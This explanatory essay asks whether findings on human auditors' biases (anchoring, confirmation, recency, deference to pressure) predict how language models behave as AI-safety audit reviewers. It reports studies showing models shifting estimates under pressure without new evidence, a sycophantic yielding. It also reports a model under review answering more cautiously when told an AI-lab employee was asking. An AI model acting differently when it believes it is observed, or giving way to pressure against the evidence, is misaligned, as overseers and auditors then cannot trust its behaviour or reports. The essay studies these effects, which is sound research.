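# What research on auditor judgment biases predicts for language models used as AI assurance reviewers

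## How audits work and where language models review AI systems

An audit is an independent examination of someone else's claim. A company states that its accounts are accurate, an outside accountant examines the evidence, and investors who cannot inspect the books themselves rely on the accountant's conclusion. Since the 1970s, researchers running experiments with practising auditors have found regular errors in their judgment, such as staying too close to the client's figures or repeating last year's assessment. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face audits of the safety of their systems, and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) do part of the reading and scoring. Researchers can partly determine whether these models make the same errors as auditors by giving them the same experiments, but the rest of the answer depends on what caused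 the errors in people.

### Who claims, who examines, who relies

Accountants use the term assurance for all work of this kind, in which an independent party examines evidence about someone else's claim and states a conclusion that third parties can rely on. In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model passed a dangerous-capability test. The test consists of 300 questions about making biological weapons, and "passed" means that the model scored below the level at which the developer's own safety policy calls for extra safeguards. The auditor has an unusual concern here, because a low score is the good result and a badly run test can also produce one.

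ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, counts three separate parties to an assurance engagement. The developer is the responsible party, which answers for the information. The auditor is the practitioner. The intended users are those who rely on the report, such as a regulator or a hospital buying the model. At least one intended user must be someone other than the developer, so a report read only by the developer's managers doesn't meet the definition. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a product team checking its own system is doing an evaluation, and that calling it an audit implies independence the team lacks.

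The auditor also needs criteria. Nobody can check the claim "the model passed" until the developer specifies which version was tested, how many attempts it had at each question and what the threshold was. The auditor can then gather evidence and conclude with either reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) or limited assurance, which rests on less work and is usually worded as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the claim is wrong". The same process applies to subjects other than financial information under the IAASB's international standard *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. For AI, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research proposed much the same arrangement in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

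Demand for this work is recent. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the official statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff assess its models from inside the company.

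Illinois, California and New York all regulate large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Illinois Act, which includes writing a risk framework and following it. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. The Act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but it is not obvious what those are for a dangerous-capability test. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. For now, AI auditors have to borrow standards from other fields, and financial auditing is the obvious source.

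### Four ways to get evidence

To check the developer's score on its 300 questions, the auditor can ask people about the test (inquiry), read the records of it (inspection), work out what the score should have been and look into any gap (an analytical procedure), or run the test again (re-performance). Auditing standards list a few more procedures, such as writing directly to a client's bank to confirm a balance, but these four matter most here. The table orders them by how much the auditor still takes on trust, from most to least.

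| Procedure | In the running example | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The auditor asks the test team how it ran the test and why the new model scored lower than the old one | The whole answer |
| Inspection | The auditor reads the test plan, the logs and the score sheet | That the records are complete and belong to the run in the announcement |
| Analytical procedure | The auditor predicts a score from the model's results on related tests, then investigates the difference | Whatever inputs the developer supplied |
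| Re-performance | The auditor runs the 300 questions again and scores the answers | That the developer handed over the right model, with the right settings |

Inquiry sits at the top because, under American auditing standards, asking the client is an important source of evidence but is not sufficient on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019) adds that the order of work matters too. Suppose a fast-food chain's profit margin has dropped. Many auditors would start by asking the client why. The article recommends that they first look up what happened to beef prices and form their own view of where the margin should be, so that they have something to compare the client's explanation with.

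The rank of analytical procedures is open to argument because it depends more on their inputs than on the method. If the auditor predicts a model's score from public results on comparable models, the developer has little influence over the prediction. But a prediction based on the developer's own figures for the previous model is hardly more independent than reading the score sheet.

Re-performance comes last, but it still depends partly on the developer. The auditor needs at least what Diakopoulos calls black-box access, the ability to give the model inputs and observe its outputs. Someone at the company has to grant that access and truthfully identify the model being tested.

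Evidence that ranks lower on trust can still be more useful. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". People know where the problems are, so an auditor can learn from a conversation which log to open, then rely on the log rather than on what was said.

### What language models do in this work

Chiodo also complained that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Language models are one response to that problem. A language-model reviewer is a model that reads evidence about an AI system or a safety claim and returns a finding, score or verdict. In 2026, these reviewers do three kinds of job.

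Language models read agent transcripts. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the transcript records what it read, wrote and did at each step. In the running example, transcripts would show whether the model got the weapons questions wrong because it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or had a search tool that crashed. Only the first supports the developer's claim. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, offers a tool called Docent that lets a user describe a behaviour in plain language and has a language model search the transcripts for passages that seem to match. Such tools are appealing when reviewers have many transcripts and limited time. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to review, among other things, "a large number of transcripts"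 from earlier training and evaluation runs. They may bring some of their own tools, but the announcement doesn't specify which.

Language models also score outputs. A model that grades or classifies a given output against written criteria is known as an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), and it is the most studied kind of language-model reviewer. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes a system that puts such judges to work on regulatory compliance. Each judge reads an answer that some other model gave to a user, and marks it between 0 and 1 on criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law and similar sources. The system multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results:

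S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the mark on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each criterion also has a minimum mark, so a model that leaks personal data cannot make up for it by being very accessible. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, the case goes to a person.

The third job is checking documents against a rule or standard. The model sees only what the developer has written about the AI system, not the system itself. In 2025, Marino, Hunter and colleagues built a test of this skill called AIReg-Bench, which consists of 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Legal experts marked whether each system broke particular articles of the EU's AI Act, and language models tried to reproduce the experts' labels. In the table's terms, this is pure inspection, so even a model that does it perfectly will approve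 a well-written account of a test that nobody ran.

So far, language models help prepare the conclusion, and a person signs it. Illinois will require the lead auditor's signature on the report and a description of the method. Readers might learn from that description that a model read the evidence.

Confidentiality may limit which models an auditor can use. The Illinois Act lets a developer forbid the auditor to copy or remove material and insist on review at the developer's premises. An auditor under those terms could hardly send the files to an outside company's model. The auditor may have to choose between a model small enough to run on a local machine and one supplied by the developer, in which case the developer's product would be reviewing the developer's claim. Dussert used local models for data protection reasons, running everything on a laptop with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.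 The models' answers agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, depending on the model.

### How to measure a bias

A single wrong verdict does not show whether the reviewer was biased, careless or ignorant. To distinguish bias from the other two, researchers hold the evidence fixed, change something that should not matter, and compare the verdicts.

A test for bias toward famous names could use 100 files like the developer's, each in two versions that differ only on the cover page. One version names a famous laboratory and the other an unknown start-up. If a reviewer accepts 70 of the claims under the famous name and 58 under the unknown one, the bias is 12 percentage points, because the evidence is identical.

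If the reviewer reads the famous-name version twice, it might accept 70 claims the first time and 69 the second, with several individual verdicts changing in both directions. This variation is random error, which shrinks when results are averaged over many readings, but averaging would not remove the 12-point effect of the famous name. An experiment on bias needs this repeat run as a baseline to distinguish random variation from an effect of the cover page.

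Lack of knowledge produces a different pattern. Suppose that in 15 of the files the score is low only because a tool crashed during the test, and the reviewer does not know how to recognise a crash in a log. It accepts all 15 claims under either name, so comparing the versions shows no difference even though the verdicts are wrong. A researcher needs to know the right answers to find this error. The remedy is to teach the reviewer about logs rather than warn it about prejudice, which would have no effect.

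The famous laboratory's record in this example might be a kind of evidence. If so, a sensible reviewer should lean a little towards the famous name, and only the excess counts as bias. The same difficulty arises throughout the literature, because most of what sways auditors, such as last year's conclusion or the client's own estimate, carries some information. Experimenters can avoid the problem by picking a cue that carries none, such as a random number or the order of the pages. They can also work out how far the cue ought to move the verdict and measure bias from there, but this is harder and leaves more room for dispute.

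Dussert tested whether judges were swayed by the order of questions, which has no bearing on whether an answer complies with the law. The judges answered the same checklist questions about the same cases in original, reversed and shuffled order. Changing the order cut one judge's agreement with the reference answers by as much as 25 percentage points. Because the test used 49 cases and small models, the size of that drop is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The judges were also often wrong in the original order, so the results show a lack of skill as well as bias.

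The same design also works on the model under review. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the model was told it was talking to an employee of an AI laboratory, its answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. This should concern auditors, because the evidence they collect can change depending on who the model is told is collecting it.

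An auditor who has read a file cannot read it afresh, so researchers usually divide participants at random, give each group one version, and compare the averages. This shows how the cover page affects a group on average, but little about how it affects any one auditor. A language model can start each run with no memory of the last, so a researcher can show it both versions of every file as often as the budget allows and see which files it judges differently because of the cover page.

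### The profession's own list

Auditors do not need persuading that they have biases. In 2011 the accounting firm KPMG published a framework for professional judgment that named five common ones. A year later COSO, a body whose guidance on internal controls many companies follow, took the list over in a paper for boards of directors. Journal of Accountancy's *I’m not biased, am I?* (2015) sets the five out with examples from accounting:

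- *Availability*: giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. The client's explanation is already on the table, and alternatives take effort to think up.
- *Anchoring and adjustment*: starting from a preliminary figure and moving too little from it. Auditors are especially exposed, because they begin with figures that management has prepared.
- *Overconfidence*: overrating one's own ability to do a task or judge accurately, which can show itself in a search cut short.
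- *Confirmation*: seeking evidence that supports what one already believes, or reading it that way.
- *Rush to solve*: deciding before considering all the data, for instance by letting a client's apparent trustworthiness settle the question of fraud. Tight deadlines and budgets make it worse.

This list is meant for teaching, and its items overlap. An auditor who accepts the first explanation and stops looking could be showing availability bias, overconfidence or rush to solve, depending on why they stopped. The list has no separate entry for misplaced trust in automated tools. Experiments need narrower definitions, so researchers tend to study one cue and one kind of verdict at a time.

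Inspectors have found the confirmation problem in real audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, reported in August 2017 that some auditors had sought only evidence that would support management's judgments and had not critically considered all the relevant evidence. Professional scepticism, the duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, is supposed to prevent this. According to the 2019 Journal of Accountancy article, auditors' checking of management's estimates was also among the three areas where PCAOB inspectors most often found deficiencies in 2016 audits.

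These reports come from real engagements with money at stake, which laboratory studies cannot match. But an inspector sees each audit with only one client and one set of facts, and has no other version to compare it with. An auditor who collected only supporting evidence may have believed the client from the start, doubted the client but run out of time, or wanted to keep the account. The workpapers, the auditor's written record of the work and its findings, would look much the same in all three cases.

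## When a finding about human auditors predicts a model's behaviour

How well a finding about auditors predicts a language model's behaviour depends on why the auditors behave as they do. Auditors may collect one-sided evidence because they believe the client, run out of time or want to keep the account. A model could also believe the developer from the start, and it could face a similar limit to running out of time if whoever set it up capped how much it could read or write, but it has no account to keep. The inspectors' finding is therefore weak evidence about models if auditors collect supporting evidence mainly to keep a paying client, and much better evidence if they do it because the client's story came first and sounded plausible.

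### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning from auditors to models has four steps:

1. Auditors show bias B in setting S.
2. Bias B has cause C.
3. Cause C, or something with the same effect, is present in the model.
4. So the model will show bias B in setting S.

Experiments on auditors directly support the first premise. Support for the second is weaker, because an experiment that changes the order of the evidence can show that order matters without showing why. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

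Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last. Evidence of it in auditors can support opposite predictions about a model, depending on what causes the bias. Suppose auditors who read the crash logs last doubt the developer's test score more than auditors who read the logs first. If this happens because the early pages fade from memory, a model that has the whole file in its context window (the text it can draw on while answering) might escape the bias. If it happens because people form an opinion on page one and adjust it with each document, a model that reads one document at a time and carries forward only a running summary would be doing much the same thing, and might show the bias too.

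If premise 3 fails, the model may still show bias B, for a reason that no auditor has. For example, the order of questions swayed the judges in Dussert's test, and fatigue can't explain that. So although the argument can justify expecting a bias, a failed premise is not a reason to skip testing for one.

### Material, memory and motive

Biases caused by the material and its order are the most likely to carry over from human auditors to models, because those causes are external to the auditor. The developer chooses the documents, writes the explanation of a low score and puts it on the first page. A model that reads the file gets the same slanted selection in the same order as a human auditor would.

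Auditors and models differ more in memory and attention. An auditor on page 400 has forgotten much of page 40 and may be confusing this client with the last one. A model does not tire, and in a fresh session it has no earlier client to confuse with this one. It may still use a long file unevenly, but experiments on tired people are a poor way to predict which parts it will use badly.

The case against applying findings about human auditors to models is strongest when those findings depend on motive, which includes fees, deadlines and the fear of blame. Wang (2026) writes in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* that a model playing an auditor "has nothing to gain or lose". Wang infers that if another person's opinion sways the model, the model is treating that opinion as information, whereas a human auditor may give way to keep a boss's approval.

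Human auditors' biases could carry over to models through training. Models learn from text that people wrote, and Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Bias is in the Details* that they pick up human biases along with human language. Developers then usually adjust a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer. People tend to prefer agreement, so this training can produce sycophancy, the habit of giving way to the user against the model's own answer. An auditor agrees with a client to keep the client's fee, and sycophancy could lead a model to agree without one, which is why premise 3 allows for "something with the same effect".

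Training on human text does not clearly predict that a model will share auditors' biases. The text also includes auditing standards, ethics codes and textbooks on bias, so a model may have learned the profession's warnings as well as its errors.

### Kennedy's framework

In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), the accounting researcher Jane Kennedy proposed a way to predict which biases a remedy would fix. Some biases, which she called strategic, come from too little effort. The auditor could be more accurate by thinking harder, but consciously settles for less accuracy to save time. Other biases, which she called data-related, come from how a person uses what is in memory or on the page, and trying harder doesn't help.

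Accountability, the need to justify one's judgment to others, gives people more reason to make an effort but doesn't add to what they know or remember. Kennedy therefore predicted that it would correct recency, which is an effort bias, but not the curse of knowledge, which is data-related, and tested both. The curse of knowledge is the inability to disregard what one already knows. For example, an auditor who knows that a company later went bankrupt may overestimate how obvious the signs were beforehand.

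The results fitted the prediction. Accountability removed recency among MBA students but did not remove the curse of knowledge in either the students or the professional auditors. The one surprise was that the auditors showed no recency even without accountability. Kennedy guessed that this was because auditors work under constant accountability and bring the habit with them.

Auditors in general may show recency bias. *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997) cites a 1992 experiment by Asare in which auditors weighed the latest evidence more heavily. In one of Chung's own experiments, where participants wrote out supporting and opposing arguments, whichever came first had the advantage. Premise 1 is therefore reliable only to the extent that it matches setting S.

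If Kennedy's guess is right, people who read only studies of professional auditors could also overlook biases in models. Auditors may have lost a bias through years of explaining their judgments to reviewers, while a model, which hasn't had that experience, could still show it.

The framework can also help users choose a remedy for a model's bias. A model's closest equivalent to effort is the amount of reasoning it does before answering, which users can often adjust. If a bias shrinks when the model reasons for longer, they can have it do more reasoning; otherwise, they have to change the material it works from. In people, the equivalent change is usually to prompt them to think of something new. In later experiments, asking people to explain why the known outcome might not have happened removed the curse of knowledge. But when Chung had auditors argue against their own judgments, the inaccurate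 judgments improved and the accurate ones got worse. With a model, it is simpler to delete the fact causing the bias and start a new session, provided that the fact wasn't useful evidence.

### Four possible results

An auditor experiment can turn out in four ways when run on a model. The table shows them for the cover-page example, assuming that auditors accept 12 percentage points more claims under the famous name.

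| Result | Definition | The model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Same direction, similar size | Favours the famous name by about 12 points |
| Amplified | Same direction, clearly larger | Favours it by 25 points |
| Absent | No more than the variation between repeat runs, in an experiment large enough to detect a human-sized effect | Favours it by 1 point |
| Reversed | Opposite direction | Favours the unknown start-up by 8 points |

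"Amplified" is the hardest of these to establish, because people and models must have done the same task with the same manipulation, and the two effects must be on a comparable scale. A model that shows a bias in 40% of cases on one test is not necessarily more biased than auditors who showed it in 25% of cases on another, since the first test may have been harder.

Even with identical tasks, the usual measure of effect size can mislead. Psychologists often divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them:

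d = (average with the cue − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Comparing the raw shifts in auditors' and models' ratings, in points or percentages, is safer than comparing Cohen's d, which divides the shift by the standard deviation of the ratings. A model's ratings can vary so little from run to run that a small shift gives a large d. For example, if a cue moves auditors' risk ratings by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5. If the same cue moves a model's ratings by 4 points, and their standard deviation is 2, d is 2. By that measure the model is four times as biased as the auditors, although the cue moved it less than half as far. In one part of Wang's experiment, four of the five GPT-6 configurations gave estimates with a standard deviation that rounds to zero.

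### What the broad comparisons found

The clearest case of models amplifying a human bias comes from moral choices. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas. The models leaned more strongly than the people towards doing nothing. Most models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could flip their advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both tendencies probably come from that training, which has no counterpart in human auditors.

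The study by Knipper and colleagues is far larger, but it has no human group, so it can't show amplification. They worked with psychologists to write 220 everyday decision scenarios covering eight biases, then varied the wording to produce 27,500 prompts for each of 45 models. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

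Those rates reflect incompetence as well as bias. One question asks whether a casually dressed man, a formally dressed man or either of them is more likely to be a photographer, and a model that guessed at random would choose the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The averages also hide large differences between biases within a single model. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer to under 1% of the questions on confirmation bias but to 47% of those on representativeness, which is judging by stereotype, as in the photographer question. The first figure offers auditors little reassurance, because a typical confirmation question asks whether someone with flu-like symptoms should request flu or strep medicine after the doctor mentions possible strep, which is very different from searching a thousand-page file for evidence against one's first impression.

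The data allow a rough version of Kennedy's test. Framing bias is a change of judgment when the wording changes, such as preferring a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate, although 89% of the second surgeon's patients survive. Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer to 39.8% of such questions. QwQ-32B, which is the same size but trained to reason step by step, gave it to 18.2%. So framing looks like an effort bias in these models, which makes sense when a single subtraction gives the right answer. More detailed prompts cut availability bias from 27.8% to 12.9% of answers, but overattribution (blaming a person's character for what circumstances explain) rose from 33.3% to 41.5% once the prompt included some context.

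*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) is the best source for a match between people and models on the same tasks. The researchers gave models the instructions from nine well-known experiments on how managers order stock, bid and forecast, all of which other teams had recently repeated with people. Most of the nine effects came out as they had with people. In one experiment, participants run a shop for 25 simulated days, buying widgets for $1 and selling them for $2, with demand set by the total of three dice. People order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers finance it, and the models did too.

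The spread of the models' answers did not match the spread of people's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the answers in one set would have to move to match the other. If five people order 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 widgets and five runs of a model all order 10, both groups average 10, but the distance is (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2.4. An average bias in auditors may come from a few people who are badly swayed by a cue that most ignore, whereas a model with the same average bias might be slightly off in nearly every review.

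The result could also arise because the models were trained on the published experiments and repeated the expected answers. Much of this literature asks whether models can replace human participants, so it reasons from models to people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have little guidance on when that inference is valid. There is no better guidance on the reverse inference, from people to models.

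The closest work to professional judgment is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o ignored it and responded to precedent, much as law students had done. No prompt that Posner and Saran tried made GPT-4o behave more like a judge.

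CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) interprets the model's similarity to students as a sign that it lacks the wisdom of experience. That interpretation depends on whether sympathy improved the judges' decisions. An audit reviewer should ignore how likeable the client's managers are. The more useful lesson is that a bias a model shares with "people" may not be one it shares with auditors, because students and professionals differed here, as they did in Kennedy's experiments.

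### The same audit case

Nobody seems to have tested practising auditors and language models side by side on the same audit case. The closest attempt is a 2024 working paper by Isack, *Replicating reason*, which used GPT-4 as the participant in audit-judgment experiments. According to Wang, GPT-4 resembled human auditors in some contexts and differed from them in others.

Wang's own experiment is more recent and covers pressure, which Isack's did not. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two open-weight families played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer, in twelve settings (one model at one level of reasoning each). The model first estimated a balance. It then received a message that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, with no new evidence. Wang measured the change as a share of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's:

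movement = 100 × (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (team's figure − client's figure)

In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills and the team expected about $1.95 million. A model that lowered its estimate from $1.95 million to $1.62 million would score −30. No auditors took this test, so the human column below comes from Wang's review of experiments that used different materials.

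| Source of pressure | Human auditors | Models in Wang's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement partner (the auditor's superior) | More willing to sign off a misstated balance | Moved in some trials in all twelve settings; GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 almost only towards caution |
| Colleague of equal rank | No significant effect on sign-off | Moved in some trials in eleven settings |
| Client's finance chief | Proposed smaller corrections, though extreme pressure could backfire | GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet never moved towards the client; Haiku and Qwen did in a minority of trials |
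| Hint of a promotion or a job | Mixed evidence; independence rules assume that it increases yielding | Moved less than without the hint in all twelve settings |

Wang describes the pattern as the opposite of the classic human one for three of the four pressures. In the terms used here, models do not yield to the client in most settings, and the career hint has the reverse effect. Models yield to a colleague, whereas the classic experiment found no significant effect in people, but that experiment used the perceived views of peers rather than a direct request. In Opus, Sonnet and the GPT-6 models, the reversal may be due to praise rather than the career hint, because both hints praised the model's work and Wang could not separate the two effects.

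No single cause explains these results. The models gave way to the partner even though they had no career to protect, so that motive isn't necessary for deference. Sycophancy predicts that they would give way to the client as well as the partner, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high and in none when the client's finance chief did. Loyalty to the firm doesn't explain the results either, since a reviewer from another audit firm moved the estimates about as much as a colleague did. The more persuasive challengers had no stake in the figure.

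The models may have learned the profession's rules from its texts. Most OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always named the client's hint of a job as a threat to independence, but they named the partner's hint of a promotion much less often. The profession's ethics code likewise lists employment with a client as a threat, but not promotion within the firm. Wang did not test this explanation.

Longer reasoning did not eliminate the bias. GPT-6 Sol raised its estimate under pressure from the partner in 53% of trials with reasoning off, 36% at low effort and 44% at high effort. Google's Gemma 4 did worse with reasoning on. When the client's finance chief called its estimate too low, it changed the estimate in every trial, compared with 6% of trials with reasoning off. Under Kennedy's distinction, these results suggest that this is not an effort bias, and that changing the information given to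 the model is more likely to help.

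## Anchoring on the developer's own figures and ratings

Wang's models had already given an estimate when somebody objected to it, whereas auditors usually see the client's figure before they estimate anything. But in an analytical procedure, the auditor checks the client's figure against an expectation that has to come from another source. Anchoring on the client's figure pulls that expectation towards it.

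Kinney and Uecker, and several later teams, found that auditors who could see the unaudited figure made estimates closer to it, according to the review by Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* Kinney and Uecker warned in *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982) that this could lead auditors to accept a materially wrong balance, meaning one wrong by enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Auditors with biased estimates also asked for extra information no more often than the others. Those early experiments did not give auditors the extra information, so they did not test how auditors would use it.

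### When a reported figure should count

A client's figure is not a random number. The client's bookkeepers have seen every invoice, and most reported figures are roughly right, so an investor who wants a best guess at the profit should give the reported one a lot of weight. The auditor has a different job. As Pike and colleagues put it, an expectation that already contains the client's figure makes the procedure circular. If w is the weight that the auditor gives the figure, then:

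expectation = (1 − w) × independent estimate + w × reported figure

reported figure − expectation = (1 − w) × (reported figure − independent estimate)

When the auditor's estimate puts no weight on the client's figure (w = 0), the auditor sees the whole gap between that figure and their own independent estimate. The gap halves at w = 0.5 and disappears at w = 1, whatever the client has reported. A weight that makes the estimate more accurate can therefore still make it less useful for checking the client's figure.

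Auditors make a mistake if they give the reported figure any weight when forming the expectation they will compare it with. After the comparison, they may count the figure towards their overall conclusion, and they are biased only if they give it more weight than its reliability justifies.

### Fifty-nine auditors and an overstated profit

Pike and colleagues extended the experiment beyond the estimate. They recruited 61 senior auditors at a training session run by one of the four largest accounting firms (the Big 4), and 59 finished the task. All of them received background on a client, three years of audited accounts and some financial ratios, and had to estimate the current year's gross profit (sales minus the cost of goods sold).

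Thirty-one of the auditors, chosen at random, also received the client's unaudited figures for the year, including a gross profit of $20.026 million. The other 28 received the same figures only after writing down an estimate. The reported profit was $1 million too high because management had not adjusted its standard costs (the planned cost of each item) to match what it had actually spent. Projecting past growth and margins forward would have given a gross profit between $18 million and $18.8 million.

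Next, the engagement manager in the case told all the auditors to investigate the rise in profit. They considered five possible causes. Two were innocent (cheaper raw materials and a shift towards more profitable products), and three were accounting errors, including the true cause. For each cause, the auditors read the result of one audit test, but no single result was enough to identify the true cause. They then chose the most likely cause and rated how reasonable the reported profit was.

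| Measure | Saw the figure before estimating | Saw it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected gross profit | $19.736 million | $18.091 million |
| First rating of the reported profit (1 = misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.52 | 4.29 |
| Ranked the test of the true cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the true cause | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Chose an innocent cause | 65% | 15% |
| Final rating of the reported profit | 6.16 | 5.14 |

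Auditors who saw the figure first did no better than guessing at random among the five causes, which would be right 20% of the time.

On these averages, w is (19.736 − 18.091) ÷ (20.026 − 18.091), or 0.85. The correct profit was $19.026 million. The auditors who saw the client's figure were on average $0.71 million too high and the others $0.94 million too low, so seeing the figure made the average estimate slightly more accurate. But it also cut the typical gap between an auditor's expectation and the reported profit from $1.94 million to $0.78 million, which is less than the error they were supposed to find. In an ordinary audit, many of them might have stopped investigating at that point. They continued only because the manager ordered them to, and most still missed the error.

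The choice of cause is the most convincing result. The final ratings differed by only about one point, which was barely statistically significant. The experiment also used a single case, with no time pressure and no superior checking the work afterwards. Giving the auditors a balanced list of causes probably made the effect look smaller than it would be in practice, since auditors who have to think of their own might come up mainly with innocent ones.

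*Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker, 2021) also reports anchoring in an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland. Auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them.

### Why the harm outlasts the estimate

Both groups had seen the same documents before they chose a cause, but in a different order. Why did the order matter so much?

On the older account of anchoring, people start at the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The anchor would then bias only the estimate, and new evidence could correct it. The psychologists Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that the number changes which facts come to mind, which they called selective accessibility. An auditor who sees $20.026 million thinks of reasons why profit might be that high, such as cheaper raw materials. Those reasons are still in mind when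 the test results arrive, and they make the innocent explanations look more plausible.

The results fit selective accessibility better. Before reading any test results, auditors who had seen the figure first rated the likelihood of innocent causes at 6.58 out of 10 on average, and of errors at 4.73. The other group rated the two kinds about equally. The first group was also less likely to choose the true cause after recognizing the right evidence. Of the six who ranked the test of the true cause as most relevant, two chose that cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group.

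Pike and colleagues also tested whether the way auditors weighed the evidence explained the difference in final ratings, and statistically it did. But the difference was small, and a comparison that depends on six people is weak evidence.

If this account is right, an auditor can't remove the bias by correcting the estimate afterwards. A language model doesn't search its memory as an auditor does, but it could have the same problem, because the reported figure stays in its context window while it writes and can affect everything it says about the evidence.

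### Management's own severity rating

Clients also supply ratings. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers of companies listed in the United States assess their own internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors in the accounts, and classify how serious each weakness is. Earley, Hoffman and Joe found in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (2008) that auditors who knew management's classification leaned towards it when judging severity themselves. Pike and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of the curse of knowledge and note that restructuring the task reduced the effect.

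Management's rating of how serious a weakness is provides the closest human parallel to a developer assigning its own model a risk level, such as "below the threshold for extra safeguards". Auditors may find it harder to move away from a rating than from a figure such as gross profit, which has a correct value that later evidence can reveal. The line between a moderate weakness and a serious one is partly a matter of opinion, so an auditor who starts from management's rating may never find evidence that rules it out.

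Auditors' tendency to favor management's category may come partly from wanting to avoid an argument, because picking a more severe category openly contradicts a client. A model has no client to lose, so this part of the tendency might not carry over.

### Anchors in general-knowledge questions

Most experiments on models copy the classic procedure from psychology, in which the researcher asks whether a quantity is above or below some number and then asks for an estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 60 questions of this kind, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They put them to 11 models, usually 100 times for each anchor, and calculated an index:

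anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Another 40 questions each came after an irrelevant number. In one, a slot machine stopped on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and large. By that standard, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large model with reasoning switched on, to 60.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at 27.3%.

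Newer models do better, at least with numbers they have reason to ignore. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt presented each anchor as coming from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable source. When the number was supposedly random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their estimates. The index, calculated here on a logarithmic scale, was 0.04 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b but 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, meaning that Qwen practically copied the anchor. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one is not a dependable remedy, since it cut Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

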